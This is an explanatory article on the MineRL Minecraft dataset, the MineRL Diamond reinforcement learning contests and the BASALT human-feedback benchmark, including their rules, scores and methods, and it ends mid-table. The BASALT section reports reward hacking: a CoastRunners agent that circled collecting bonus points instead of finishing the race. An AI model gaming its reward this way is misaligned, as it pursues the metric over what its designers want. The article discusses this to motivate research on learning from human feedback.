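# William Guss and Minecraft as a research platform for AI agents

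## What is MineRL, and what did it add to Minecraft as a testbed?

MineRL (pronounced "mineral") is a collection of recorded human play from the video game Minecraft, with software for training AI agents inside the game. William Guss, then a PhD student at Carnegie Mellon University, created it with Brandon Houghton and five colleagues, and the group released it in 2019. Researchers had already been running agents in Minecraft for about three years, but mostly in small, simplified settings. MineRL added tasks set in the ordinary game and tens of millions of recorded moments of people playing it.

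Guss studied pure mathematics at Berkeley before joining Carnegie Mellon's machine learning department under Ruslan Salakhutdinov. His commitment to equal access to AI came from growing up in a low-income neighbourhood of Salt Lake City without basic access to computing resources, according to a short biography in *NeurIPS 2019 Competition* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2021), a proposal first posted in 2019 for a contest built on the data. By 2020 he was also a research scientist at OpenAI, according to Microsoft's *MineRL sample-efficient reinforcement learning challenge*, a post about the contest's second year. He later co-founded General Agents, a startup whose software agent operates a user's computer, and reportedly moved with it to Project Prometheus, a company that Jeff Bezos co-leads, according to SiliconANGLE's *Jeff Bezos’ Project Prometheus reportedly acquires AI startup General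 Agents* (2025), which drew on a Wired story.

### Trial and error, and learning from examples

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes its world, picks an action, and receives a new observation and sometimes a numerical reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so early on it acts more or less at random. It has to get some reward by chance before it can start learning.

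The best-known systems of the time needed a great deal of play to learn, according to figures in *MineRL* (Guss, Houghton and colleagues, 2019), the paper that introduced the dataset. Standard methods needed between 44 million and over 200 million frames to reach human level on Atari games. DeepMind's AlphaStar used 200 years of StarCraft II play, and OpenAI Five used more than 11,000 years of Dota 2. All of these had poor sample efficiency, meaning they needed a lot of interaction with the environment to reach a given performance. According to the contest proposal, a shrinking share of the field could afford to reproduce such results, and real-world systems such as self-driving cars cannot go through so many attempts.

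An alternative is to show the agent how people do it. A demonstration is a recording of a person playing, with what was on screen and which action the person took at each moment. The simplest way to use demonstrations is behavioural cloning, which trains a model to predict the human's action from what the human saw. The agent then plays by acting on its own predictions. This needs no reward and no practice in the game, but errors compound. An agent that strays from what a human would do lands in a situation missing from its training data and makes further mistakes, as Rohin Shah, then a PhD candidate at Berkeley, explained in Scientific American's *AI Takes on Popular Minecraft Game in Machine-Learning Contest*, a reprint of a Nature article from November 2019. Many researchers therefore combine the two approaches, starting from demonstrations and improving by trial and error, and MineRL's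 creators mainly had this combination in mind.

### Why Minecraft?

Minecraft takes place in a three-dimensional world of blocks, generated by an algorithm so that each world is different. Players see the world in first person and change it by cutting down trees, digging for ore and building shelters. The game sets no single objective. Science News' *AI can learn real-world skills from playing StarCraft and Minecraft* contrasts this with StarCraft, in which every player's one goal is to overpower an opponent.

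Minecraft's limited structure comes largely from its items. Guss and colleagues counted 371 of them, linked by prerequisites, and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to cover them all. To get a diamond, for instance, a player gathers wood to make a wooden pickaxe, uses it to mine stone for a stone pickaxe, mines iron ore with that, smelts the ore in a furnace, and makes an iron pickaxe that can mine the diamond.

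Chains like this are hard to learn by trial and error, because an agent acting at random almost never completes one and gets the reward at its end. Guss told Nature that an agent playing at random might chop down a tree or two within the contest's limit of eight million steps. "Exploration is really, really difficult," he said, whereas imitation gives "a good prior about your environment". Scientific American's *This AI Speedrunner Taught Itself to Play Minecraft* reported that Google DeepMind's Dreamer has since collected diamonds without being shown how to play, though Guss was talking about what was possible within the contest's limit.

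The proposal also gave more practical reasons. An agent in Minecraft has a body in varied, changing surroundings, which Guss and colleagues compared to the problems of robotics. Researchers were already using Minecraft, and entrants would probably know it because it was the second-best-selling video game ever.

In interviews, Guss talked more about money than about the game. He told the BBC, in *Minecraft diamond challenge leaves AI creators stumped*, that "throwing massive compute at problems isn't necessarily the right way" to advance the field, and that it leaves the training of agents in complex environments to rich corporations. He gave Microsoft two arguments for lowering the cost of entry. One was social justice, since the benefits of AI should reach people without large resources. The other was scientific, since more kinds of entrants would bring more kinds of solutions. Neither argument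 is specific to Minecraft, and any other game would have served if, like Minecraft, it was too hard for simple trial and error and familiar enough to attract many people.

### What Malmo had already made possible

Microsoft laid the groundwork for MineRL with Malmo, a platform for AI experiments built on top of Minecraft. Johnson, Hofmann and colleagues introduced it in 2016 in *The Malmo Platform for Artificial Intelligence Experimentation*. Microsoft describes it as a modification for the Java version of the game, plus code that lets agents sense and act inside it. Linn (2016) reported in *Researchers use Minecraft for AI research* that the company opened Malmo to everyone in July 2016 after a private preview. It ran on the main operating systems, worked with several programming languages, and supported tasks ranging from 3D navigation to scenes in which agents compete or cooperate with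 each other or with people.

Minecraft was already used for AI research and contests before MineRL. The 2019 MineRL proposal listed three earlier contests: a challenge for pairs of cooperating agents, a competition to generate whole settlements on unfamiliar terrain, and the MARLÖ tournament for groups of learning agents.

Guss and colleagues wrote that many Minecraft studies kept to toy tasks, often with two-dimensional movement, discrete positions or artificially confined maps, because the full game was too hard for the methods of the day. Science News covered two experiments in simplified settings like these. Caiming Xiong of Salesforce and colleagues trained an agent in a simple building full of blocks, where it learned to reuse old skills in new tasks. It picked the right block out of several 94 percent of the time, against 29 percent for an agent that could not draw on earlier learning.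 Priyam Parashar and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, put an agent in a two-room building with a gold block in the far room and blocked the doorway with glass, which the agent worked out how to smash. Both experiments produced real results about learning, but their settings bore little resemblance to the game people play.

Minecraft also lacked a large public dataset of human play, although Malmo used standard formats for sharing recordings. According to the dataset paper, StarCraft II was the only complex, unsolved domain that already had both a simulator and a large dataset, and it has no open 3D world for an agent to walk around in.

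### How the team recorded people playing

Researchers can hire online workers to label photographs, but to record gameplay they usually have to build a new system for each game and find players for it. The Carnegie Mellon group ran its own public Minecraft server, which players found through the ordinary server lists. Each volunteer gave consent on a web page, under a protocol that the university's ethics board had approved, and then installed a plugin for the Minecraft client, the program on the player's own computer.

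The plugin recorded packets, the messages that pass between the player's client and the game server, rather than video of the screen, and streamed them to the team's repository. On the server, players chose a task and earned in-game currency in proportion to the reward they collected. In open-ended play, which has no reward function, they earned currency for time spent, so that the payment would not push them towards any particular goal. The in-game economy and the server's community kept people coming back, and the data kept growing without extra cost.

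At the repository, software replayed the stored packets into a Minecraft client and reconstructed what each player had seen and done. The large advantage over video was that the game redrew every scene from scratch, so the team could change the textures, lighting or camera position to produce a new version of the same session. During the replay, the software could also read the game's internal state and automatically label events, such as a player chopping down a tree or finishing something like a house. The contest organisers later used the redrawing to test entries on versions of the game that the entrants had never seen.

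MineRL was a group effort. Microsoft called it the "brainchild" of a Carnegie Mellon team, which seems about right. According to the proposal, Cayden Codel, an undergraduate, had been developing and helping to manage the data pipeline since June 2018 and built many of the server's features and minigames. Phillip Wang, another undergraduate, was a core contributor to the dataset.

### What the dataset contains

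The first release, MineRL-v0, contains over 60 million state-action pairs, one for each "tick" of the game, at 20 ticks a second. The state is a colour image of the player's view plus game data: what the player is carrying, items just collected, health and level, distance to any objective, and details of any open menu. The action covers every key press, mouse movement of the view, clicks in menus, chat messages, and compound actions such as crafting an item. Each recording also includes its score, the number of deaths, and when the player earned rewards.

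In the dataset paper, Guss and colleagues put the total length of the recordings at "500+ hours", while Scientific American reported about 1,000. At 20 state-action pairs a second, 60 million pairs come to roughly 830 hours, so the paper's figure looks like a cautious minimum. The recordings come from 1,002 player sessions, averaging about 50 minutes each. The number of pairs overstates the variety in the data, since two frames a twentieth of a second apart are nearly identical. Most of the demonstrations are expert-level, which Guss and colleagues defined by the average completion times of players with at least five years' experience. They also kept beginners' recordings for research on learning from imperfect examples.

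Six tasks have a set goal:

- Navigate: reach a spot about 64 blocks away, with a compass that gives only its approximate location.
- Treechop: collect 64 units of wood, starting in a forest with an iron axe.
- ObtainIronPickaxe, ObtainDiamond, ObtainCookedMeat and ObtainBed: start at a random place with nothing and end up with the named item.

Other recordings come from Survival, the standard open-ended mode, in which players choose their own goals. The team implemented the set tasks in Malmo and wrapped the simulator in the interface of OpenAI's Gym, a common convention in which a program sends an action and receives an observation and a reward. Researchers could then start an agent, or load the human recordings, in a few lines of code. An agent could train in the same game, and on the same tasks, as the people in the recordings.

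### The first baselines

Guss and colleagues ran four methods on what they considered the easiest tasks, Treechop and Navigate. Navigate came in a "sparse" version, which rewards the agent only on arrival, and a "dense" version, which also rewards each bit of progress towards the goal. Two of the methods were pure reinforcement learning. DQN, a deep Q-network, estimates how much future reward each action will bring, and A2C, advantage actor-critic, more directly adjusts the agent's rule for choosing actions. The third, pretrained DQN, trained first on expert demonstrations and kept them in its memory when it began to play. The fourth was behavioural cloning.

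The team reduced the image to 64 by 64 greyscale pixels and cut the thousands of possible action combinations to 10 discrete actions. Each reinforcement learning agent trained for 1,500 episodes, or about 12 million frames. The behavioral cloning agents trained on expert recordings of each task until their performance peaked. A method's score was its best average reward over any 100 consecutive episodes.

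| | Treechop | Navigate (sparse) | Navigate (dense) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median human | 64.0 | 100.0 | 164.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 43.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Pretrained DQN | 4.2 | 6.0 | 95.0 |
| DQN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| A2C | 2.6 | 0.0 | -1.0 |
| Random play | 3.8 | 1.0 | -4.4 |

Agents in Treechop start with an axe and are surrounded by trees, but DQN and A2C did no better than random play after 12 million frames of trial and error. Cloning reached about two thirds of the human score, though its results varied widely between episodes. On dense Navigate, DQN did better than cloning. It scored 55.6 without human data and 95.0 when pretrained on it, while cloning alone scored 5.6.

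Guss and colleagues concluded that methods using human data did better on every task. This is true of the best method on each task, but not of every method, as the cloned agent on dense Navigate shows. Pretrained DQN also had access to expert demonstrations on Treechop and still barely beat random play. Demonstrations clearly helped in 2019, but how much depended on the method and the task, and a researcher could not have predicted from these numbers which combination would work.

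The experiment also covered much less than the full game. The reinforcement learners in the table chose among only 10 actions, although the contest proposal said that imitation now allowed basic reinforcement learning to deal with Minecraft's "full, unrestricted state- and action-space". Only behavioural cloning was also run without the 10-action limit, with similar results. None of the four methods was tested on obtaining a diamond, which requires several more steps after the wood. Guss and colleagues set that task for outside teams in a public competition the same year.

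## What did the diamond competitions test, and what did they show?

In the MineRL Diamond competition, teams had to build an agent that could start a game of Minecraft with nothing and get a diamond. It ran in 2019, 2020 and 2021 as part of NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. No agent got a diamond in the first two years. Some did in the third, but only in a new track that dropped most of the contest's limits.

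### The task and its scoring

In the task, ObtainDiamond, an agent starts with an empty inventory at a random place in a newly generated world. The agent sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of what it is carrying, and it chooses an action 20 times a second. An attempt, or episode, ends when the agent gets a diamond, dies, or has taken 18,000 steps, which is 15 minutes of play. Guss and colleagues wrote in the 2019 proposal that human players usually make the iron pickaxe, the last tool they need, in under 10 minutes.

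Because so few agents would ever reach the diamond, the organisers also rewarded an agent the first time it got each item on the way:

| Item | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Log | 1 | 1 |
| Planks | 2 | 3 |
| Stick | 4 | 7 |
| Crafting table | 4 | 11 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | 19 |
| Stone | 16 | 35 |
| Furnace | 32 | 67 |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | 99 |
| Iron ore | 64 | 163 |
| Iron ingot | 128 | 291 |
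| Iron pickaxe | 256 | 547 |
| Diamond | 1,024 | 1,571 |

An agent's score was its total reward, averaged over many episodes. Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues (2022) explained in *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition* that the rewards rose steeply so that an agent that sometimes got close to a diamond would beat one that reliably collected the early items.

The steep rise in points also makes the averages easy to misread. The items before the diamond are worth 547 points in total. The 2019 winner, a team called CDS, averaged 61.61 over 100 episodes, which is less than an agent would score by making a furnace every time and then stopping. CDS's agent made an iron pickaxe, the next-to-last item in the chain, at least once, but it can have done so in at most 11 episodes, since 12 would have pushed the average above 61.61. By the same arithmetic, more than half of its episodes must have ended before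 the agent mined any iron.

### What the rules were for

In most reinforcement learning contests, teams submit a trained agent, so a team with more computers can train for longer. Finalists in MineRL Diamond instead submitted the code that trains the agent. The organisers ran this code starting from random weights (the numbers that a neural network adjusts as it learns), so earlier training gave nobody an advantage. In 2019 they also deleted every file over 4 megabytes from the submitted code, in case it contained a trained network, according to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020).

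During this training, an agent could take at most 8 million steps in the game. At 20 steps a second, that is about 111 hours of play, or about 444 full-length episodes. Standard methods had needed far more steps even for Atari games, so the limit encouraged teams to use the human recordings in MineRL-v0. Skipped frames counted towards the limit, so an agent that acted only on every fourth frame got no extra play.

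The organisers also trained each final entry on fixed hardware, for six days on specified cloud machines in 2019 and for four days on a single graphics processor in 2020 and 2021. Guss, Milani and colleagues wrote in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions* (2021) that they chose the 2020 processor as an upper limit on what a consumer might own.

Finally, the organisers trained and tested the finalists' entries in a version of the game that the teams had never seen. It had altered actions and different textures, which are the images that cover Minecraft's blocks. A method that depended on trees being a particular shade of brown would probably fail there. Teams received a separate set of textures for practice, so they could check for this kind of weakness before submitting.

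### 2019: human recordings without practice

Guss was lead organiser of the first contest, which attracted 47 teams and 662 submissions. No agent obtained a diamond. CDS won with a score of 61.61, ahead of mc_rl with 42.41 and i4DS with 40.80.

All nine top teams reduced the number of actions their agents could choose from, for instance by removing actions that human experts almost never took. Seven used the human recordings. Six, including the top four, used hierarchical reinforcement learning, which divides a long job among several policies (rules for choosing actions) and uses another policy to select which one to run. CDS did all three, and during training it adjusted how often the agent learned from human examples versus its own play.

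More surprisingly, the team mc_rl came second with an agent trained entirely on human recordings, using none of the 8 million frames. The team karolisram used no human data and came ninth with a score of 7.87. Milani and colleagues gave both teams research prizes for taking such opposite approaches. The contest aimed to promote the use of demonstrations alongside trial and error. CDS combined the two and scored about 45 percent higher than mc_rl. Practice in the game may well have helped, but the teams' methods also differed in other ways.

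### 2020: actions without names

The 2019 rules let teams design actions by hand, as long as the design did not depend on what was happening in the game. Teams put a lot of effort into this, and the organisers considered it a way of building in knowledge of Minecraft. For 2020, the organisers, again led by Guss, banned it. The new rules prohibited even a combined action such as walking forward for two seconds (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*). The organisers also hid what the actions meant, which made the ban easier to enforce.

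Normally, a program can read that the agent is holding three logs and can send a named command such as "attack". In 2020 the program received the inventory as a list of 64 numbers and had to send its action as another list of the same length. None of the numbers had a readable meaning, so teams could no longer write rules like "if you have a log, make planks".

The organisers made these lists with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks trained together. One network, the encoder, turns an original action into 64 numbers. The other, the decoder, turns 64 numbers back into an action. Training reduces a loss, or measure of error, which consists of three penalties:

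- The first is for any difference between the original action and the one that comes back after encoding and decoding.
- The second is for encoded numbers that fall outside the range from -1 to 1. It grows with the overshoot, so a value of 1.3 costs 0.3.
- The third is for invalid actions. The organisers drew random lists of 64 numbers from the allowed range and penalised the decoder when its output was not something an agent could do in the game.

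Guss and colleagues trained the networks until the error was at most one part in a trillion. With an error this low, an agent can still perform every original action, and almost any list of numbers it sends will do something. They encoded the inventory in the same way, and they changed the encoding for the final round so that a team could not benefit from working out the first one. They left the image unencoded because they wanted agents to learn from pixels.

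Choosing 64 continuous numbers at every step is very hard for a learning algorithm. *SEIHAI* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) describes the entry of the team HelloWorld, which first tried a standard method for continuous actions and got poor results. Like many others, the team then used K-means clustering, which treats each recorded human action as a point in space, sorts the points into a chosen number of groups, and represents each group by its average. The agent can then pick from a short list of typical human actions, although the actions are unlabeled.

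The team michal_opanowicz used 120 groups and NoActionWasted used 150. NoActionWasted found that with fewer groups, some rare but important actions were missing from the choices available to the agent. Crafting a pickaxe is an example of a rare but important action, since a player does it once or twice in a game and spends most of the remaining time walking and digging.

Guss and colleagues attributed the spread of K-means to the new design, which they said had "completely prevented" teams from shaping actions by hand. But every baseline the organisers supplied already used K-means, and MineRL's documentation included a page on how to apply it, *K-means exploration*, so teams did not have to discover the method themselves. The obfuscation replaced hand-designed actions with learned ones, but it produced less variety than the organisers might have hoped for.

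The second contest, in 2020, had 95 teams, and again no agent got a diamond. In the original ranking, cit-ec.de came first with a score of 72.51, followed by HelloWorld with 39.55 and a third entry with 13.29. Cit-ec.de's method trained a network to pick out the parts of an image associated with reward, such as tree trunks, without anyone labelling them. The organisers later disqualified cit-ec.de for breaking the rules, according to Kanervisto and colleagues, who did not specify which rule. That left HelloWorld in first place.

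Scores were generally lower in 2020 than in 2019. The top nine final scores averaged 16.42, down from 25.84, and cit-ec.de accounted for almost half of the 2020 total. The obfuscation is the most likely reason, since the task and the 8 million frames were the same, although the training time also shrank from six days to four.

HelloWorld's entry divided the task into five parts: chopping trees, crafting a wooden pickaxe, digging stone, crafting a stone pickaxe, and searching for iron. The team trained a separate agent for each of the first three. For the stone pickaxe, the agent chose at random from a small set of crafting actions until one worked, which Mao and colleagues found quite effective. A scheduler, trained on the human recordings, decided which agent should act. A simple rule such as "move on after the first reward" would have broken the contest's rules. It would also have failed,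 because the first log earns a point but a wooden pickaxe takes at least three logs.

The team had fewer relevant examples than the size of the dataset suggests. Only 211 of the MineRL-v0 recordings come from ObtainDiamond itself, and most of the rest show people doing smaller tasks, such as chopping trees.

### 2021: the first diamonds

By 2021 the organisers thought their restrictions were limiting the contest to people who were highly skilled in reinforcement learning. They kept the 2020 rules in a research track and added an introductory track, where teams could pursue the diamond "by any means necessary", in the words of AIcrowd, the platform that hosted the contest. Entrants to the new track saw the ordinary, readable actions. They could write behaviour by hand, train for as long as they liked on any hardware, and submit the finished agent.

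Guss was still an organiser, and AIcrowd listed him first in the team. Anssi Kanervisto and Stephanie Milani shared first authorship of the paper on the results. Guss was not a co-author, but Kanervisto and colleagues thanked him in the paper as one of the other organisers.

X3, a team from the Chinese company Tencent, won the research track with 76.97. Like HelloWorld, it split the task into parts and ran K-means on the human actions for each part. Lin, Li and colleagues (2021), in *JueWu-MC*, describe two additions that helped its agent gather resources:

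- A network learned which part of the image each action affects. An attack changes the block in front of the agent, for example, while a camera movement shifts the whole view. This told the agent where to look.
- A second network learned to tell situations from successful attempts apart from those in failed ones. The agent then received a small extra reward for getting into the first kind and a penalty for the second.

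X3's score was almost double HelloWorld's and the highest in the restricted contest's three years, but it was below the 99 points an agent would get by making a stone pickaxe every time and stopping there. WinOrGoHome came second with 22.97, using imitation alone. SneakySquids came third with 14.35 after adapting GPT-2, a language model, to predict players' actions. The team found that a model already trained on text learned faster than the same kind of model starting from nothing.

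The introductory track produced far higher scores. WinOrGoHome won it with an average score of 645.55, and its agent obtained a diamond in 21 of 100 episodes. Those 21 episodes account for about 330 points of the average. The other 79 must therefore have averaged about 400 points, so many of them must have reached the iron pickaxe.

The team gave its agent 20 hand-designed actions and used its knowledge of Minecraft to block some of them when they would be useless. It also added its own rewards to guide the agent through the chain of items. The agent then trained by trial and error for 2.5 billion frames, equivalent to about four years of continuous play and more than 300 times the research track's limit.

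### Were the limits too strict?

Kanervisto and colleagues suggested that 8 million frames might be too few because an agent so rarely meets the most important moments of the game. To make a wooden pickaxe, it has to craft a table, place it on the ground, face it, and then choose the right crafting action. This happens at most once in an episode, so about 450 episodes give a learning algorithm very few chances to learn it. The research track's agents often failed at this point. A programmer can handle the final crafting step with a single "if" statement, and the winner of the introductory track showed no similar drop in success there.

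WinOrGoHome had hand-designed actions and rewards as well as more practice, so its diamonds do not show that practice made the difference. X3's two entries suggest that knowledge of the game mattered a lot. In the introductory track, X3 wrote nearly all of its agent's behaviour by hand and used learning only to chop trees. That agent scored 442.38 and got a diamond in 10 percent of its episodes, while the team's research track entry scored 76.97. The limits and the ban on programming in what every Minecraft player knows probably both prevented diamonds. The contest was meant to test whether agents could learn without such programmed knowledge, and under its conditions they could not regularly get past the iron stage.

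The simulator was also slow. One copy of MineRL ran at no more than 300 steps a second, even on several processor cores. At that speed, the full 8 million frames take more than seven hours, not counting the time the agent spends learning. This is manageable for one training run, but a team has to try many versions of a method to find good settings. Kanervisto and colleagues contrasted this with the Minecraft-like game that Danijar Hafner built from scratch, which let him compare algorithms in more depth.

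The rules capped the computing power used in the final training run but not in the experiments beforehand, which is a serious problem for a contest meant to lower the barrier to entry. To help, in 2019 the organisers gave 50 people who lacked computing power $500 each in cloud credits, and each top team from the first round another $1,500. Even so, the best valid entry in 2020 came from researchers at Huawei and two Chinese universities, and the 2021 winner came from Tencent. The cap usefully reduced the computing power needed to reproduce a result, but developing a winning entry could still take much more.

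The number of individual entrants to the competitions fell from 1,115 in 2019 to 707 in 2020 and 468 in 2021. In their 2020 proposal, Guss and colleagues had expected 1,300 participants and more than 1,000 submissions. They received about 500 submissions, fewer than the year before, and partly blamed the pandemic for the drop. Entrants also told the organisers that getting started had been too difficult. The 2021 organisers responded with the introductory track and with tutorials that ran in a web browser without installation. Submissions rose to 1,190, the most in any year, although the number of teams dropped to 59. The easier track seems to have led entrants to submit much more often without attracting more of them.

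The organisers also had trouble enforcing the ban on using knowledge of Minecraft, though limits on frames and training time were simple to check. In 2019 a committee had to read the teams' code by hand, which took more hours than planned, and entrants repeatedly asked what the rule allowed. Later rules were more detailed. AIcrowd's 2021 version, for example, let teams reward an agent for finding something new, but not for approaching objects that looked like trees. Obfuscation made some violations harder to commit, but the organisers later disqualified a winner they had announced in 2020, and they still had to inspect code in 2021.

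Although the names of actions were hidden, entrants still knew that they were playing Minecraft and that wood comes before stone. HelloWorld's five agents follow the order of the game's items, even though a learned scheduler switches between them. Guss and colleagues acknowledged that knowledge of the game had influenced the choice of hierarchical methods. They proposed also training each submission on a different game, with the same kind of encoding, to see whether the method still worked. The 2021 research track kept the 2020 design and its single game, so the contest never ran that test.

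## How did BASALT use human judgment to evaluate agents?

BASALT, the Benchmark for Agents that Solve Almost-Lifelike Tasks, was a contest in building Minecraft agents for tasks that have no score. The organisers described each task in a paragraph of English, and people watched videos of the agents and chose which one did better. The contest ran at NeurIPS in 2021, alongside MineRL Diamond, and again in 2022. Entrants could use almost any method that did not extract extra information from the game's simulator, whereas the Diamond organisers had worked hard to stop entrants from using their knowledge of Minecraft.

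### Why leave out the reward?

Agents often find ways to earn a reward that the designer never intended. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021), the contest proposal, gave the example of an agent that learned to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. It kept circling to collect power-ups for bonus points and never finished the race. The proposal argued that training treats a reward function as the full definition of good behaviour, even though the function is only evidence of what its designer wants and may be flawed or incomplete.

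The contest was meant to promote learning from human feedback, in which people train agents with demonstrations, comparisons or corrections instead of a hand-written reward. Researchers usually tested such methods in environments built for reinforcement learning, by measuring how much of the true reward the agent earned. But in these environments, an agent can sometimes score well without any information about the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that plays badly dies or gets stuck, so an agent driven purely by curiosity gets a high score without ever seeing the score. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, an agent that received the same reward at every step still reached about a third of expert performance, because staying upright correlates with scoring well. In Minecraft, by contrast, an agent can survive for a long time without getting any closer to building a house.

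The organisers also hoped these methods would be useful outside games. They imagined an assistant whose user asks it to buy a diamond necklace without realising that this would leave her unable to pay the rent. Nobody can list in advance every case in which the assistant should stop and check, but it could learn to check whenever a person in its place would. They thought the same methods could help regulators. Legislators cannot formally define "fair" or "safe", but they could require companies to train systems to match what a reasonable person means by those words. The organisers also cited the argument that powerful agents with wrongly specified objectives could cause an existential catastrophe, and called learning objectives from people a natural approach.

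They acknowledged that people disagree, and that learning from feedback can only match a particular person's judgment. A Minecraft contest could test an assumption behind the larger arguments, that the methods work on loosely described tasks, but it could not settle these issues.

### Who ran it?

Rohin Shah, by then a research scientist at DeepMind, led the contest. He created it out of frustration at the lack of good benchmarks for learning from preferences. Guss was one of the proposal's 13 authors. The proposal describes his earlier work on the MineRL dataset and the first Diamond contest, but doesn't describe a specific role for him on BASALT.

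BASALT depended heavily on MineRL. It used MineRL's software and player-recording system, and the submission process AIcrowd had developed for Diamond. The two contests also shared a website and an online community. Guss's contribution through this earlier work is much easier to establish than any influence he may have had on BASALT's tasks or scoring.

There is no sign that Guss took part in the 2022 edition. He did not co-author its proposal or its retrospective, *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023), and the retrospective's acknowledgements do not mention him. Brandon Houghton, who created MineRL with Guss, worked on both editions.

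### The four tasks

Entrants had to submit an agent for each of four tasks:

- FindCave: starting on a plain, find a natural cave.
- MakeWaterfall: starting in the mountains with water and tools, make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it. Minecraft has no camera, so in 2021 the agent threw a snowball to mark the moment of the picture, and in 2022 it ended the episode.
- CreateVillageAnimalPen: build a pen next to a village house and get two animals of the same kind into it.
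- BuildVillageHouse: build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

In 2022, an agent had 3 minutes for the cave, 5 each for the waterfall and the pen, and 12 for the house. A program can check whether a player has placed water, but one that recognises a scenic view or a matching building style is much harder to write.

The organisers supplied demonstrations of every task and a baseline agent trained on them by behavioural cloning. On the waterfall task, the 2021 baseline learned to walk to waterfalls but usually did not make one, presumably because people spend only a tiny fraction of the recordings pouring water.

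Entrants also had no score to tell them whether a change to their agent had helped. For quick tests of methods that learn from comparisons, Shah and colleagues suggested going back to a MineRL task with a reward, such as chopping trees, and simulating the human judge. If agents A and B earn rewards R(A) and R(B), the simulated judge prefers A with probability

exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))]

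The number β sets how reliably the judge picks the agent with more reward. With β at 0.1, for example, the judge prefers an agent with 30 logs to one with 20 about 73 percent of the time.

### From pairs of videos to a score

The organisers ran each submitted agent in test worlds it had not seen and recorded videos. A human rater read the task description, watched two agents attempt the task in the same world, and chose the better one or called a draw.

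TrueSkill, a rating system, turned these choices into scores. For each agent, it keeps an estimate of skill and a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. A win raises the estimate and a loss lowers it, and the change is larger for a new agent than for one with a long record. The organisers chose which agents to compare next to learn as much as possible from each answer. *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (Shah, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports that they needed thousands of comparisons to get a reasonably stable ranking, and that each agent's estimate still had a standard deviation of about 0.7.

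Each agent had a separate TrueSkill score for each task, so the organisers had to combine four scores into one. Their original plan was to subtract the average score on the task, μ, and divide by the standard deviation of the agents' scores, σ. This puts all tasks on the same scale, but it goes wrong when every agent performs about equally on a task. Then σ is tiny, and dividing by it turns small differences into large ones. The organisers therefore never divided by less than 1:

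normalised score = (x − μ) / max(σ, 1)

Suppose three agents have these TrueSkill scores on two tasks:

| | Cave | House | Average without the floor | Average with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 28 | 24.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Agent B | 25 | 25.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent C | 22 | 25.1 | 0 | −0.45 |

On the cave task σ is 3, so A gets 1 and C gets −1. On the house task σ is 0.1, so without the floor A would get −1 and C would get 1, and all three agents would tie overall. C's lead of 0.2 on houses, well within the uncertainty, would cancel A's lead of 6 on caves. With the floor, the house scores are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and A wins.

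The floor determined the winner in 2021. All the entries did about equally poorly on the house task, with normalised scores between −0.12 and 0.18. Dividing by the actual spread on every task would have raised the fourth-placed team's 0.18 to almost 2, moved obsidian from second place to first, and dropped the winner, KAIROS, to fourth. A drawback of the floor is that it gives the most weight to tasks on which agents differ the most, and KAIROS owed its win almost entirely to the waterfall task.

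### 2021: three methods, three good tasks

About 300 people registered in 2021, and 10 teams submitted agents for all four tasks.

| | KAIROS | obsidian | NotYourRL | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | −0.23 | 1.07 | 0.44 | −0.26 |
| Waterfall | 2.81 | 0.21 | 0.13 | −0.43 |
| Pen | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.59 | −0.04 |
| House | −0.06 | 0.15 | 0.03 | −0.12 |
| Average | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.55 | −0.21 |

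KAIROS combined learning with hand-written behaviour. One network, trained on about 82,000 human-labelled images, sorted what the agent saw into 12 categories, such as caves, animals and water. A second network learned from the demonstrations how to walk to useful places. A hand-designed controller switched between the second network and scripted actions. In the cave task, for example, a script threw the snowball once the first network gave a high probability that the agent was in a cave. The controller also estimated the agent's position from its past actions and Minecraft's known walking speed.

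The obsidian team used IQ-Learn, an imitation method that learns from demonstrations how valuable each action is in each situation. These values implicitly define both a rule for acting and a reward function. Unlike behavioural cloning, the team's version also learns from the agent's own play. The team added a network with memory, which helped the agent swim and, more importantly, stay near its waterfall after making it. The team used the same approach for all four tasks with few changes.

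NotYourRL planned to learn a reward function from people's choices between short clips, and then train the agent to earn that reward. The team ran out of time to collect those choices, so it used rules to pick the preferred clip instead. The rules ranked clips of people above clips of the agent, clips of the agent above random play, and later clips above earlier ones from the same attempt. The resulting reward model predicted the preferred clip with over 80 percent accuracy on all four tasks, but training on its rewards did not visibly improve the agent. The team left the reward model out and submitted an agent trained only by imitation.

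A reward model could get many of those labels right by learning to tell a person's movements from an agent's, which would not help an agent find a cave. The team thought real human feedback would probably have helped. None of the top three teams used live human feedback during training, although the rules allowed up to ten hours of it. The contest produced useful work on imitation and image labelling, but its first year hardly tested learning from people's comparisons.

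Shah and colleagues also thought it plausible that a second evaluation would rank the top three differently, although all three were far ahead of everyone else. Even on FindCave, which was meant to be the easiest task, the best agents succeeded much less often than people.

### 2022: scripts beat feedback

The organisers changed several things for the second year, according to AIcrowd's *Welcome to NeurIPS 2022* (2022). Agents now played with an ordinary keyboard and mouse, so crafting meant moving a cursor through menus. Entrants could start from pretrained Minecraft models, including OpenAI's Video PreTraining (VPT), so their agents could already move around the game world. The organisers also offered a $100,000 award for human-level performance on at least three tasks, meaning that raters preferred the agent to human players at least half the time.

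Sixty-three teams entered, up from 37, and made 504 submissions, up from 271. The organisers also had raters compare the agents with two expert players and an agent that acted randomly.

| | Human 2 | Human 1 | GoUp | UniTeam | voggite | Baseline | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 2.52 | 1.94 | 0.31 | 0.56 | 0.21 | −0.43 | −1.80 |
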